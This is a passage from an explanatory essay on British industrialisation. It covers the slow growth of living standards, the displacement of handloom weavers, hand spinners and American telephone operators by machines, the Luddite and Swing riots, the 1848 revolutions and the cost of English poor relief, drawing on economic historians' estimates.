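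Clark also believed that output had grown very slowly, by 29% per person between 1760 and 1860. To reach this figure, he argued that tax evasion had hidden much of national income in 1801, so Britain was richer at the start than earlier historians had thought. His evidence was that rents in charity records were higher than the tax returns implied. Allen replied that those were rents on new leases, which exceed average rents when prices are rising, as they were during the war with France. The Broadberry estimates are closer to Allen's view on this point, with output per worker growing by 64% between 1770 and 1860.

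Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates differ from Feinstein's because of how they measure working time. Most earlier estimates of yearly income assumed a fixed 250 days of work a year. Humphries and Weisdorf instead divided the yearly pay of workers hired by the year by a day labourer's daily wage, to find how many days the labourer would have had to work to earn the same amount. Their figures imply 305 days in the 1780s and 353 in the 1840s.

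The yearly worker could buy a third more in the 1840s than in the 1780s, but a 16% rise in days worked, from 305 to 353 a year, would explain about half of that growth. Humphries and Weisdorf say that any gains for working people probably required longer working years. The same correction applies to output per worker, and Allen acknowledges that some of the productivity growth he reports may come from people working more.

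But 353 days is hard to believe, since a year without Sundays has only 313. By the 1840s, workers with yearly contracts may simply have been better paid than day labourers, in which case their incomes do not represent those of ordinary workers. The sample is also small by then, with 20 recorded payments for the 1840s compared with 152 for the 1780s. About a quarter of the estimated income in the 1840s is the assumed value of the food and lodging that many yearly workers received. The series is good evidence that a fixed 250-day year is wrong, but weaker evidence on how fast incomes grew after 1800.

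None of these series accounts for living conditions. Allen notes that Britain built its industrial cities as cheaply as it could because capital was so scarce, and that the urban environment suffered. A family that moved to one of these cities for a higher wage might have been worse off than the wage suggests.

Allen and Crafts nevertheless agree that living standards lagged behind productivity for decades. Crafts's own figures show output per worker rising 44% between 1770 and 1840, while the real consumption wage rose only 27%. Both also find that profits grew and rents shrank as shares of national income, and that wages grew much faster after the 1830s. They agree, too, that an average can hide disaster in a single trade, such as handloom weaving.

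### Why living standards rose so slowly

Workers made slow progress largely because there was little growth to share. On the newer figures, output per worker rose by only 25% between 1770 and 1830, so workers would have gained slowly even if they had received all of it. Crafts points out that famous inventions took a long time to affect the whole economy. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13% of the workforce as late as 1851. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and its largest contribution came after 1850, nearly a century after James Watt patented his engine. There were probably too few new machines to explain most of what happened to the average wage, even if they had large effects on particular trades.

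War and trade policy are the main alternatives to technology as an explanation. The wars with France, together with bad harvests, raised food prices in the early nineteenth century. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, then kept food expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. The figures in *Unreal wages?* fit the wartime part of this explanation well. The cost of the basket rose by 76% between the 1780s and the 1810s, and the income of a worker employed by the year bought barely more in the 1810s than in the 1780s. In the 1820s prices fell by 23% while money pay hardly changed. Nearly three-quarters of the gain in real income between the 1780s and the 1840s came then.

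Feinstein's earnings data suggest a different timing. Adjusted for Allen's prices, they show almost no improvement in the 1820s, even though the war was over. The real consumption wage then rose by 17% between 1840 and 1850, the decade of the Corn Laws' repeal. Cheaper food may have caused part of that rise, but on Allen's theory, the heavy investment in railways during the 1840s would also help explain it.

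Allen sets aside both war and the Corn Laws because his model can reproduce the course of wages without them. That argument is weak on its own, since different explanations can fit the same facts. His argument about the period after 1870 is stronger. The model tracks the rise in wages reasonably well without including imported grain, so cheap American wheat was probably not the main reason for that rise.

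He also rejects the idea that a reserve of underemployed farm workers held wages down, as the economist Arthur Lewis argued for poor countries in 1954. Only 36% of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75–80% in the countries Lewis had in mind. British poor relief also paid men to stay in their villages, which reduced the flow of labour to the towns.

Population growth is the explanation with the strongest evidence. The population grew by about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts cites estimates that the pre-industrial English economy could support growth of slightly under 0.5% a year without wages falling. By 1820 there were 35% more people than that limit allowed. In earlier centuries, each extra 1% of population had cut wages by about 0.7%, so the extra people should have lowered wages by about 25%. Instead, real consumption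 wages were 12% higher than in 1770, which Crafts regards as a good result in the circumstances.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021; revised and published in a journal in 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from six centuries of English data. It uses the Black Death of 1348 as a natural experiment, because the plague killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. The rise in wages that followed shows how strongly wages responded to the number of workers. The paper's estimates imply that before industrialisation, a population 10% larger meant wages about 7% lower, which matches the figure Crafts cites. England's population then grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. The paper concludes that this growth explains the stagnation of wages, in contrast to the common view that capital took most of the gains from new technology.

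Their study shows that population growth could have held wages down by itself, but it does not rule out that machines contributed. They assume that employers paid workers exactly what an extra worker added to output, and their model has no machines that take over workers' tasks. They also measure wages by the pay of unskilled building workers, whose jobs the new machines hardly affected.

Allen used his model to test the effect of population growth. Without it, the pause in wages disappeared. When he held technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. The pause therefore occurs in his model only with both population growth and faster technical progress. Each increases the need for capital, and owners' savings could not keep up with the two together. Population growth alone was not enough to hold wages down after 1860, when they rose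 strongly although population grew as fast as before.

Allen attributes the later rise in wages to the capital Britain had accumulated by then. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that wages also rose because production had come to depend less on land. A growing population runs short of land much more slowly when its energy comes from coal rather than from crops, animals and wood. They estimate that by 1860, a 10% larger population lowered wages by only about 4.5%.

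## What happened to the workers whose trades were mechanised?

Wage series record only what people in work earned, so anyone who loses their only paid work drops out of them. Historians therefore have to follow individual trades to see how mechanisation affected the workers it replaced. Good evidence survives on British handloom weavers, British hand spinners and American telephone operators, and the three groups fared very differently.

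### Handloom weavers

In 1788 about 108,000 people in Britain wove cotton on handlooms, mostly at home. The work was easy to learn and required little equipment, so cheap machine-spun yarn drew in many more people, and by 1820 there were 240,000 weavers. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

Those earnings may have helped to destroy the trade. Allen (2016), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that weavers' high earnings made the power loom worth developing, because each machine saved more in wages. Inventors could therefore introduce quite inefficient looms that would not have paid if weaving had stayed cheap. Early in the nineteenth century, a power loom was barely faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home.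 Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833.

Acemoglu and Johnson trace how mechanisation affected pay and jobs, using figures that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910. Pay is in shillings (s) and pence (d), with 12 pence to the shilling.

| | 1806 | 1820 | 1831 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 40,000 |
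| Cotton factory workers, spinning and weaving | 90,000 | 126,000 | 187,000 | 331,000 |
| Handloom weaver's weekly pay | 20s 0d | 8s 3d | 6s 3d (1830) | – |
| Factory worker's weekly pay | 10s 1d | 10s 4d | – | – |

Weavers' pay fell long before they lost their jobs. Between 1806 and 1820 their money wage fell by 59% while their numbers grew by 30%. After allowing for prices, they earned about a quarter in 1820 of what they had earned in the best years. Hourly pay fell even further, because weavers were paid by the piece and worked longer as rates dropped. By the 1830s they worked perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. A family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833, of which more than 4 went on rent, loom repairs and similar costs.

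Some of this evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament for help and had reason to exaggerate. But the Hammonds found similar accounts in reports from people who had no sympathy for the weavers.

The power loom explains only part of the fall in weavers' pay. Factory pay barely changed between 1806 and 1820, so nearly all of the drop in the cotton industry's average wage came from the weavers. More than half of that drop had happened by 1815, when there were only a few thousand power looms and about 200,000 weavers. Newcomers crowding into an easy trade and wartime disruption of exports probably did more than the power loom to lower pay early on. Once power looms spread in the 1820s, weavers' pay had no prospect of recovering.

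Weavers were slow to leave their trade. The historian David Landes attributed this to men's unwillingness to give up their independence for factory discipline, but until the 1820s there were also few factory jobs to go to. There were still 240,000 weavers in 1831. Since some must have died or retired each year, the steady total means that new people were still taking up the loom when it already paid less than factory work. The number of weavers then fell by about 7% a year from 1831 to 1839, and faster after that. Old age and death would probably have removed only 3% or 4% a year, so many weavers must have left in the middle of their working lives.

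The cotton industry employed roughly 370,000 people in both 1820 and 1850, so its total employment doesn't show that handloom weaving, its largest occupation, nearly disappeared in between. Most of the remaining handloom weavers were adult men, while most early factory workers were women and children. Allen argues that power looms cut costs partly because the women who minded them earned much less than the men they replaced.

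### Hand spinners

Hand spinning was a much larger trade. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, which summarises his 2026 article, Schneider estimates that it employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, or 8% of the population. Probably only farming employed more. His earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that spinning employed up to 20% of all women and children.

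Historians disagree about how well spinning paid. Allen's theory that high wages led to mechanisation rests partly on a rise in spinners' earnings in the mid-eighteenth century. Humphries and Schneider (2019) dispute that rise in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*. Either way, families relied on the money. Women could fit spinning around other jobs, and in some months it was the only paid work they could get.

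Machines took over cotton spinning from about 1770, and wool and flax spinning later. By the 1830s factories had replaced hand spinning entirely. As early as 1780, one pamphleteer proposed taxing the machines because they were replacing workers.

No national unemployment figures exist for this period, so Schneider worked from more than 200 written sources, of which three surveys are the most useful. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden's study of the poor found only a handful of places where women had little or only seasonal work. In 1834 a government commission on poor relief asked parishes about women's employment. Of the 1,563 that replied, 14% reported no work for women, 34% reported little or only irregular work, and 19% reported seasonal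 work. Some parishes were counted in both of the last two groups.

Schneider then compared places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. All of them had work for women around 1770, and more than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women. Spinning had filled the months when farms needed nobody, so its disappearance often left women short of work for only part of the year. Similarly, threshing machines later took away male labourers' winter work.

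Other changes between 1770 and 1834 could account for part of this. The population grew fast, and farming slumped after the wars with France, which would have reduced work in the fields. Factory yarn sold everywhere, so no district kept its hand spinners and could serve as a comparison. But several parishes named the loss of spinning without being asked, and women were already suffering from it before the slump. Fordham University's *Observations . . . on the Loss of Woollen Spinning* reproduces a complaint from about 1794. Its author thought that the men and boys who combed wool might find other work, but that labourers' wives and daughters in ordinary country parishes had no other work they could do at home.

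Few of the spinners could have found jobs in the new mills. In 1851 less than 1% of the population worked in factory jobs directly created by the new spinning technology, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. This was partly because men operated the mule, which became the most common machine in nineteenth-century cotton spinning, after women had worked the spinning jenny, the first machine in wide use. Schneider estimates that about 7.5% of the population would have needed other work.

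Some former spinners took up the handloom, but cotton weaving had room for only a minority of them. It gained about 132,000 handloom workers between 1788 and 1820, fewer than a fifth of the 700,000, even if every new weaver was a former spinner. The weavers were also concentrated in Lancashire, while spinners lived all over Britain. The Hammonds' view that the growth of weaving soon absorbed the displaced spinners may be true of the cotton districts, but it is not true of the country as a whole.

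We do not know how many spinners found work elsewhere. Schneider accepts that some did, in trades outside textiles, and many women still had seasonal farm work. In the 1834 replies, many parishes reported a lack of work. This is evidence against a preference for housework or leisure as a general explanation of why women left paid work during the Industrial Revolution, though some scholars have argued for it. Schneider suggests that the loss of spinning is an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. That is harder to establish, because so much else affected women's work over those 150 years.

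### Telephone operators

The American evidence is stronger, because some cities kept their telephone operators long after others had replaced them. In 1920 telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators at any one time. AT&T, which dominated the industry, hired no Black operators until after 1940. Turnover reached as much as 40% a year, so perhaps one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

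Mechanical switching let callers connect their own calls by turning a dial. In AT&T's network, 32% of telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchanges changed over in 1978. In any one small city, though, the changeover took only minutes, after two or three years of preparation.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company records and local newspapers to date these switches. They studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940, and measured the effect by comparing changes in employment:

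effect of dial = change in cities that switched − change in similar cities that had not

This works if employment in the two groups would otherwise have moved in step. Larger cities tended to switch first, so the calculation adjusts for population. Feigenbaum and Gross also found that employment had followed similar paths in both groups beforehand. The timing also depended partly on local managers' decisions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until 1939.

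After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell immediately by 50–80%. To find out what became of the women who already had the job, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Women are hard to follow in census records because most changed their surname when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch, where descendants had linked their relatives' records.

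Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, about a third below the usual rate. The switch made women over 25 about 7 points less likely to have any job, and it had a smaller, less certain effect on younger women's employment.

Operators who kept working often moved to lower-paying occupations. Compared with operators whose cities had not switched, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to have done so, and their occupations typically paid 5% or 6% less. These figures use the typical pay for women in each occupation in 1940, so they miss any pay cut within an occupation. A 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 51 had work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company again. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

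Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. About 40% of 16- to 25-year-olds in the study worked, and the switch had no measurable effect on that rate. But the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way, and the lost operator jobs had employed only about 0.7% of young women. The employment rate alone therefore doesn't show whether other jobs replaced them.

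The growth of other occupations suggests that other work replaced the lost telephone operator jobs. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points, as typists and secretaries by 0.5, and as beauticians by 0.1. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new tasks for workers who had become available.

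The replacement jobs were slightly worse on average. Waitresses earned less than operators, and the typical pay of young women's occupations fell by about 1%, or 2% for those aged 16 to 20. This loss to later cohorts was mild compared with the losses of the older operators.

The telephone companies themselves offered young women little new work. They needed technicians to maintain the equipment, but these were mostly men. They still needed operators for long-distance calls and enquiries, but preferred experienced women for this more complex work. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 69% of the industry's operators in 1920, but only 28% by 1940.

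### Existing workers or the next generation?

A trade can shrink without putting anyone out of work if it shrinks no faster than people leave it anyway, as English bootmaking seems to have done. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), a post on an economics blog, describes a study of more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. As bootmaking mechanised, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Few established bootmakers lost their jobs, and the craft declined because young men stopped entering it.

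Workers leave some trades much faster than others. If 3% of a workforce leaves each year through age or death and nobody new joins, it halves in 23 years. At the telephone companies' turnover of 40%, it halves in about 16 months, less time than AT&T needed to prepare an exchange for the dial. Most young operators would soon have left anyway, so the switch did most harm to women who had meant to stay, mainly the older ones. Handloom weavers fared worse after 1831, when their trade shrank about twice as fast as age and death alone would have shrunk it.

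Job counts can miss much of the harm to existing workers. From 1806 to 1820, they would have shown handloom weaving as a thriving trade because anyone could join it and many did, but competition drove down all weavers' pay. The bootmaking figures are also job counts, so they do not show whether the remaining craftsmen had to accept lower pay.

How the next generation fares depends mostly on whether other local employers want the same kind of worker. Weavers' children could get factory jobs, which by 1820 paid more than handloom weaving but only half of what weavers had earned in 1806. In most American cities, offices and restaurants hired the young women who would once have become telephone operators.

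Country parishes in the 1830s had no such employers. A woman who was 20 in 1770 would have been 84 by the time of the poor relief survey, so many of the women the parishes described as short of work had never lost a spinning job, having grown up after the work had gone. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in American cities that depended on manufacturing or that the Great Depression had hit hard. Feigenbaum and Gross found that new jobs there did not make up for the lost switchboard work, so young women who had never been operators also lost out.

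## Did new machines cause riots and revolutions?

Some workers who lost out to machines destroyed them. The most famous were the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire and nearby counties they smashed the frames that made stockings and lace. In Yorkshire they attacked shearing frames and gig mills, which finished woollen cloth, and around Manchester they attacked cotton mills and power looms.

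Only some Luddites objected to new technology. Midlands knitters had worked on stocking frames for more than two centuries. They wanted employers to pay the old piece rates, stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and stop selling shoddy stockings cut from wide pieces of knitted cloth. In Yorkshire, skilled men objected to the machines themselves because the machines were replacing them, as History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* explains. Trade unions were banned, so breaking an employer's machines was also one of the few ways workers could bargain with him.

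The government responded mainly with force. It sent about 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO, and magistrates sent spies to the Luddites' meetings. A speaker in Parliament complained in 1812 that ten of the people at one meeting near Manchester were spies who had incited the others.

Early in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Accounts differ on the earlier law. The Victorian Web dates the death penalty for machine-breaking to 1721, but History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur* lists the penalty from that year as transportation to a penal colony. The second account better fits the Nottingham court's decision in March 1812 to sentence seven Luddites to transportation. The authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813, three of them for murdering the mill owner William Horsfall, according to History Revealed's *Your guide to the Luddite movement*.

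The main wave of attacks ended by December 1812, though isolated ones continued until 1816. EBSCO attributes the decline to both the repression and an improving economy. Power looms kept spreading as the attacks declined, so the timing of the attacks depended on more than the number of machines. In 1811 many textile workers were already in severe distress, partly because the war with France had disrupted exports.

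In 2015, the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote that the role of workers' fear of machines in both the Luddite attacks and the farm riots of 1830–32 "has been greatly exaggerated". The records of the farm riots are detailed enough to test that claim.

### Captain Swing and the threshing machine

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Farm labourers did this work by hand in winter, beating the crop with a hinged stick called a flail, and earned up to half their winter income from it. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but farmers bought many more threshing machines after 1810. Each worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-powered machine as by hand, and about ten times as much with a water-powered one.

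The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties. About 3,000 incidents took place over the next two years, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Labourers burned barns, drove out the officials who ran poor relief, and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

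Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to find out whether threshing machines had caused the unrest. No census of farm machinery existed, so they looked for the machines in newspaper advertisements for farms for sale or lease, which often listed equipment. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 and found 549 advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, in 466 parishes. They also included machines that appeared in official surveys of farming.

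Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of those without one. After adjusting for differences such as population density and the share of people in farming, Caprettini and Voth found that each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make machines look less harmful than they were. Some other feature of a parish might have encouraged both machines and riots, which would make machines look more harmful. The records also miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had ever had an advertisement for one. Many parishes that seem to have had no machines therefore had them, which blurs the difference between the two groups.

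Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrumental variable. Early threshing machines paid only on wheat, because oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. Heavy clay soil in Britain held water and was hard to work, so farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter land. A parish with heavy soil therefore had less use for a machine, for reasons that had nothing to do with how angry its labourers were. The calculation has the same form as the one for birthdays and schooling:

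effect of one machine = difference in riots ÷ difference in machines

A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a similar parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.4 riots per machine, and another version of the calculation gives 6.6.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per threshing machine is too large to take literally. The records contain about 600 machines, which would account for about 3,800 riots, more than actually took place. Allowing for machines missing from the records doesn't change that total. If the records include only one machine in nine, each machine caused about 0.7 riots, but there were nine times as many machines. The estimate's margin of error runs from about 3.2 to 9.5 riots per machine, and at the low end machines would account for nearly two-thirds of the riots. In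 the simple comparison, machines account for only 7% or 8% of the riots, but that share is probably too low because so many machines are missing from the records. The study is good evidence that threshing machines caused unrest, but their share of the riots remains very uncertain.

### Could soil have affected the riots in another way?

The estimate would be wrong if soil had affected riots in some other way, so Caprettini and Voth checked whether parishes with heavy soil already differed from the rest. They found no meaningful differences in occupations, population density, poor relief per person or the share of land under cereals. Soil was also unrelated to riots before 1830.

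These checks have weaknesses. The figures on occupations come from 1801 and those on poor relief from 1803, so they can't show changes in the three decades before the riots. If the farming slump after the wars with France hit wheat-growing parishes hardest, their labourers would have had another reason to riot, and the soil method would overstate the machines' effect. The check on earlier riots is also weak, because newspapers yielded only 679 incidents from 1758 to 1829.

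Evidence on unemployment helps distinguish between the two explanations. Caprettini and Voth's 2019 manuscript of *Rage Against the Machines* includes figures for 574 parishes from the poor relief survey of the 1830s. Unemployment averaged 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and each recorded machine added about 2 points to that gap. Machines made no difference to summer unemployment. Threshing machines would take away work only in winter, whereas a general slump in wheat farming should have reduced summer work too.

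The manuscript also breaks down the riots by type. About three-quarters of the extra riots in parishes with threshing machines involved something other than machine-breaking, such as arson or threatening letters. This matters because labourers can attack a machine only where there is one, so a link between machines and machine-breaking alone would prove little.

Caprettini and Voth changed their instrument twice before publication. In an early 2017 version, they used a United Nations measure of how well land suits wheat. In a 2018 policy brief, they combined wheat suitability with river flow, since water could drive the machines. They found a link between machines and riots with all three instruments. This is partly reassuring, and the river evidence is particularly so, because riots were more common near flowing water even within areas with similar farming. But researchers who try several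 instruments have more chances to find one that gives a clear result, and all three depend at least partly on wheat.

### Why did some places riot more than others?

Machines seem to have caused more unrest where labourers had few other jobs to turn to. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from 15 manufacturing centres, such as Manchester and Birmingham. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. Labourers near a growing town could leave for a job there. This fits the Hammonds' view that attacks on spinning machines stopped after 1779 because handloom weaving was booming.

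The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land. Enclosure turned commons into private fields, so labourers could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep there and depended more on wages. When they then lost their winter work to a machine, they had little else to live on.

Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive. The soil method became too unreliable when they split the parishes into groups, so they used simple comparisons instead. Parishes near industry could have been calmer for other reasons. For example, farmers there had to compete with factories for workers and may have paid higher wages before any machine arrived.

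The loss of threshing work was also unusually large. Farm labourers were the biggest occupational group in most English counties, and they all lost work in the same season. The machines created few jobs for these labourers, because farmers ran them with horses, women and boys. By contrast, the dial telephone displaced a much smaller group, most of whom would soon have left the job anyway.

The riots began in 1830, a year of bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Machines do not explain this timing, since farmers had been buying them for decades. The riots also spread from village to village, and parishes closer to the first outbreak had more of them. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the unrest to a wildfire. He says someone will always throw a match, so we need to explain why the forest was dry. On this view,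 the machines helped make the countryside prone to unrest, and the harvest and the news from abroad set it off.

The abstract of Caprettini and Voth's 2017 working paper, last revised in October 2019, reported that farmers in riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards and that patenting fell there too. The policy brief made similar claims. Neither the December 2019 manuscript nor the main text of the published article repeats them, and the published abstract reports the finding on enclosure instead. Caprettini and Voth may have cut the material for space, since the journal prints only short papers. Until they publish the evidence, the claim that the riots slowed technological change remains unconfirmed.

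### From riots to revolution

Neither the Luddites nor the Swing rioters overthrew the British state. The Duke of Wellington lost office as prime minister in November 1830, while the Swing riots were spreading, but he had just refused to reform Parliament. The riots may have helped the reformers who won in 1832.

In 1844, handloom weavers in the Prussian province of Silesia were also struggling to compete with machine-made cloth, much of it British, and the merchants who bought their work kept cutting what they paid. In June the weavers wrecked merchants' houses and stores in two villages. Prussian troops killed eleven people and ended the revolt within days. The revolt became famous across Germany, but the Prussian government did not face a revolution until March 1848.

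The price of bread and other food rose sharply between the two events, as harvests failed across much of Europe from 1845. Poor households at the time spent two-thirds to three-quarters of their income on food. Berger and Spoerer (2001), in *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848*, argued that this crisis did more to set off the revolutions than new ideas or long-term social problems did.

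The researchers collected grain prices for 1820 to 1850 from 27 European states and predicted each year's price from those of the previous five years. They counted a price more than two standard errors above the prediction as a shock that families could not have planned for. They defined revolution broadly to include both widespread political violence and major constitutional reforms that rulers granted to prevent it.

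| | Grain-price shock in 1845–47 | No shock |
|---|---|---|
| Violent revolution in 1848 | 15 states | None |
| Reform to prevent a revolution | 5 states | Denmark |
| Neither | Norway | England, Finland, Russia, Spain, Sweden |

The pattern holds in 25 of the 27 states, but the 21 states with revolutions are not independent cases. Eleven were German and four more were parts of the Habsburg Empire, and they traded grain with one another and followed the same political news. Expensive food also isn't enough to cause a revolution. Berger and Spoerer note that a similar rise in prices in 1854–55 caused no unrest. Ireland, which they left out because comparable prices were not available, suffered a famine in the 1840s and arguably had no revolution.

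Grain prices had fallen a long way by the time the revolutions began in early 1848, but Berger and Spoerer think a slump in industry prolonged the crisis. Families that spent more on bread had less left for clothes and other goods, so workshops and factories lost customers. Credit also became scarce, and many textile firms failed. In 1848 textile output fell by 24% in Prussia, and manufacturing output fell by 11% in France. After allowing for the disruption caused by the revolutions themselves, Berger and Spoerer attribute about a third of the Prussian fall and a quarter of the French one to the earlier rise in grain prices.

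A slump of this kind could look to a weaver much like the effect of a machine, since either could leave him without orders. But demand for cloth recovered when bread got cheaper, while competition from power looms continued.

### Why did Britain have no revolution?

The revolutions of 1848 did not break out where industry was most advanced, which suggests that machines were not their main cause. Britain was the most industrial country in the world, and its government stayed in control even though the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men, held mass meetings that spring. Belgium, the most industrial country on the Continent, avoided widespread violence by making reforms. Violent revolutions broke out in Hungary and the Papal States, which had hardly begun to industrialise. But a lack of machines does not predict revolution any better, since Russia had even less industry in proportion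 to its size and had no revolution.

Food prices are a better explanation. In 1847 wheat cost 17% more than its 1838–45 average in London, 55% more in Berlin and 59% more around Paris. Britain had relaxed the Corn Laws in 1842 and repealed them in 1846, which may have limited the increase there. English manufacturing grew by 4% in 1848, while output in France and Prussia collapsed. Berger and Spoerer found that English industry depended less on the harvest, and continued railway spending also helped steady the economy.

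England's wheat price in 1847 was closer to the cut-off than the table suggests. It was 1.8 standard errors above the prediction, and the cut-off was two. The growth of England's industry is therefore stronger evidence than its wheat price that it escaped the crisis. An industrial economy may even have made Britain more stable in 1848, because fewer of its jobs depended on what farm workers and the urban poor could spend after buying bread.

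Political conditions could also have helped England avoid a violent revolution. England and the Netherlands spent far more per person on poor relief than the other countries for which Berger and Spoerer found figures, and neither had a violent revolution. England also had a relatively liberal government. Comparing repressive and liberal states, Berger and Spoerer found that repression made a revolution more likely to turn violent but not more likely to happen. Liberal government may therefore help explain why British protest stayed mostly peaceful, but it does not by itself explain why Britain had no revolution.

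Machines could still have contributed to the revolutions indirectly. Decades of competition from factories had left many craft workers poor, and poor families suffer most when bread becomes expensive. Berger and Spoerer did not measure mechanisation, so their results can't rule this out. They also don't provide support comparable to the parish evidence for 1830, which shows more unrest in places with more machines.

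Expensive bread may have led to revolutions, rather than the riots that threshing machines caused, because it affected more people. A threshing machine took work from labourers in one village and saved money for the farmer who employed them, and the army could deal with the riots one district at a time. Bread prices hurt most of the population at once, including the crowds in the capital cities, where the revolutions of 1848 were most intense. Opponents of the old governments were already there, and their demands for constitutions and wider voting rights could unite people whose economic complaints had little in common.

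## How did industrialising states respond to unrest and poverty?

Within five years of the Swing riots, Parliament had widened the vote, made poor relief harder to get and required towns to set up police forces. The labourers who had rioted gained little from these changes, since they did not get the vote in 1832 and many of them depended on the relief that Parliament restricted in 1834.

### The cost of poor relief

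From 1601, every English parish had to support its own poor. Parishes raised the money through a local property tax called the poor rate, so the strain fell on local taxpayers rather than the Treasury. The table below gives the economic historian Peter Lindert's estimates of relief as a share of GDP, alongside spending per person adjusted for inflation. Both come from a survey by George Boyer, a historian of the English Poor Law.

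| | Poor relief as a share of GDP | Real spending per person (1803 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1748–50 | 0.99% | 46 |
| 1776 | 1.59% | 64 |
| 1803 | 2.15% | 100 |
| 1821 | 2.66% | 114 |
| 1831 | 2.00% | 108 |
| 1841 | 1.12% | 62 |
| 1861 | 0.86% | 60 |
| 1881 | 0.70% | 69 |

Machines can account for only part of the increase up to 1821. More than a third of it had happened by 1776, when spinning machines had barely begun to spread, and more than two-thirds by 1803, before farmers bought threshing machines in large numbers.

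Falling wages and expensive bread also pushed up the cost of poor relief. In fifteen southern grain-growing counties, the real pay of farm labourers fell by about 19% between 1767–70 and 1795. In May 1795, after a steep rise in food prices, magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income, whether or not its head had a job. The minimum rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. Such allowances became notorious, but parishes typically introduced them in years of high prices, such as 1795–96 and 1800–01, and withdrew them when prices fell. Many southern parishes also supported labourers who had no work in winter, and made weekly payments to labourers with four or more young children. These family payments cost more as the population grew.

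Farmers who hired labourers benefited from this winter relief. They also dominated the parish meetings that ran it, because people who occupied more property had more votes. A farmer could lay off labourers after the harvest, let the parish support them, and hire them again in summer. Shopkeepers and family farmers helped pay for the relief even though they employed nobody. This arrangement would have made a threshing machine even more profitable for its owner, since his neighbours helped support the men it displaced. Some of the rise in relief was therefore a subsidy to employers.

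Poor relief cost least where the factories were. In 1812 it cost about 7 shillings per person in Lancashire and 33 in Sussex. But factories could still cause poverty elsewhere. Southern villages had lost their hand spinning to northern factories, so Lancashire gained jobs while parishes elsewhere paid for the resulting poverty. Boyer counts the loss of spinning and other home industries among the causes of rising relief spending in the south, but his figures don't allow a separate estimate of its share.

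Politics probably affected the overall level of spending more than any of these economic changes did. Boyer points out in *Politics and Welfare* that no other western European country increased relief so quickly between 1780 and 1820, although others also had wars and bad harvests. Spending then fell sharply after 1834, while machines were still spreading.

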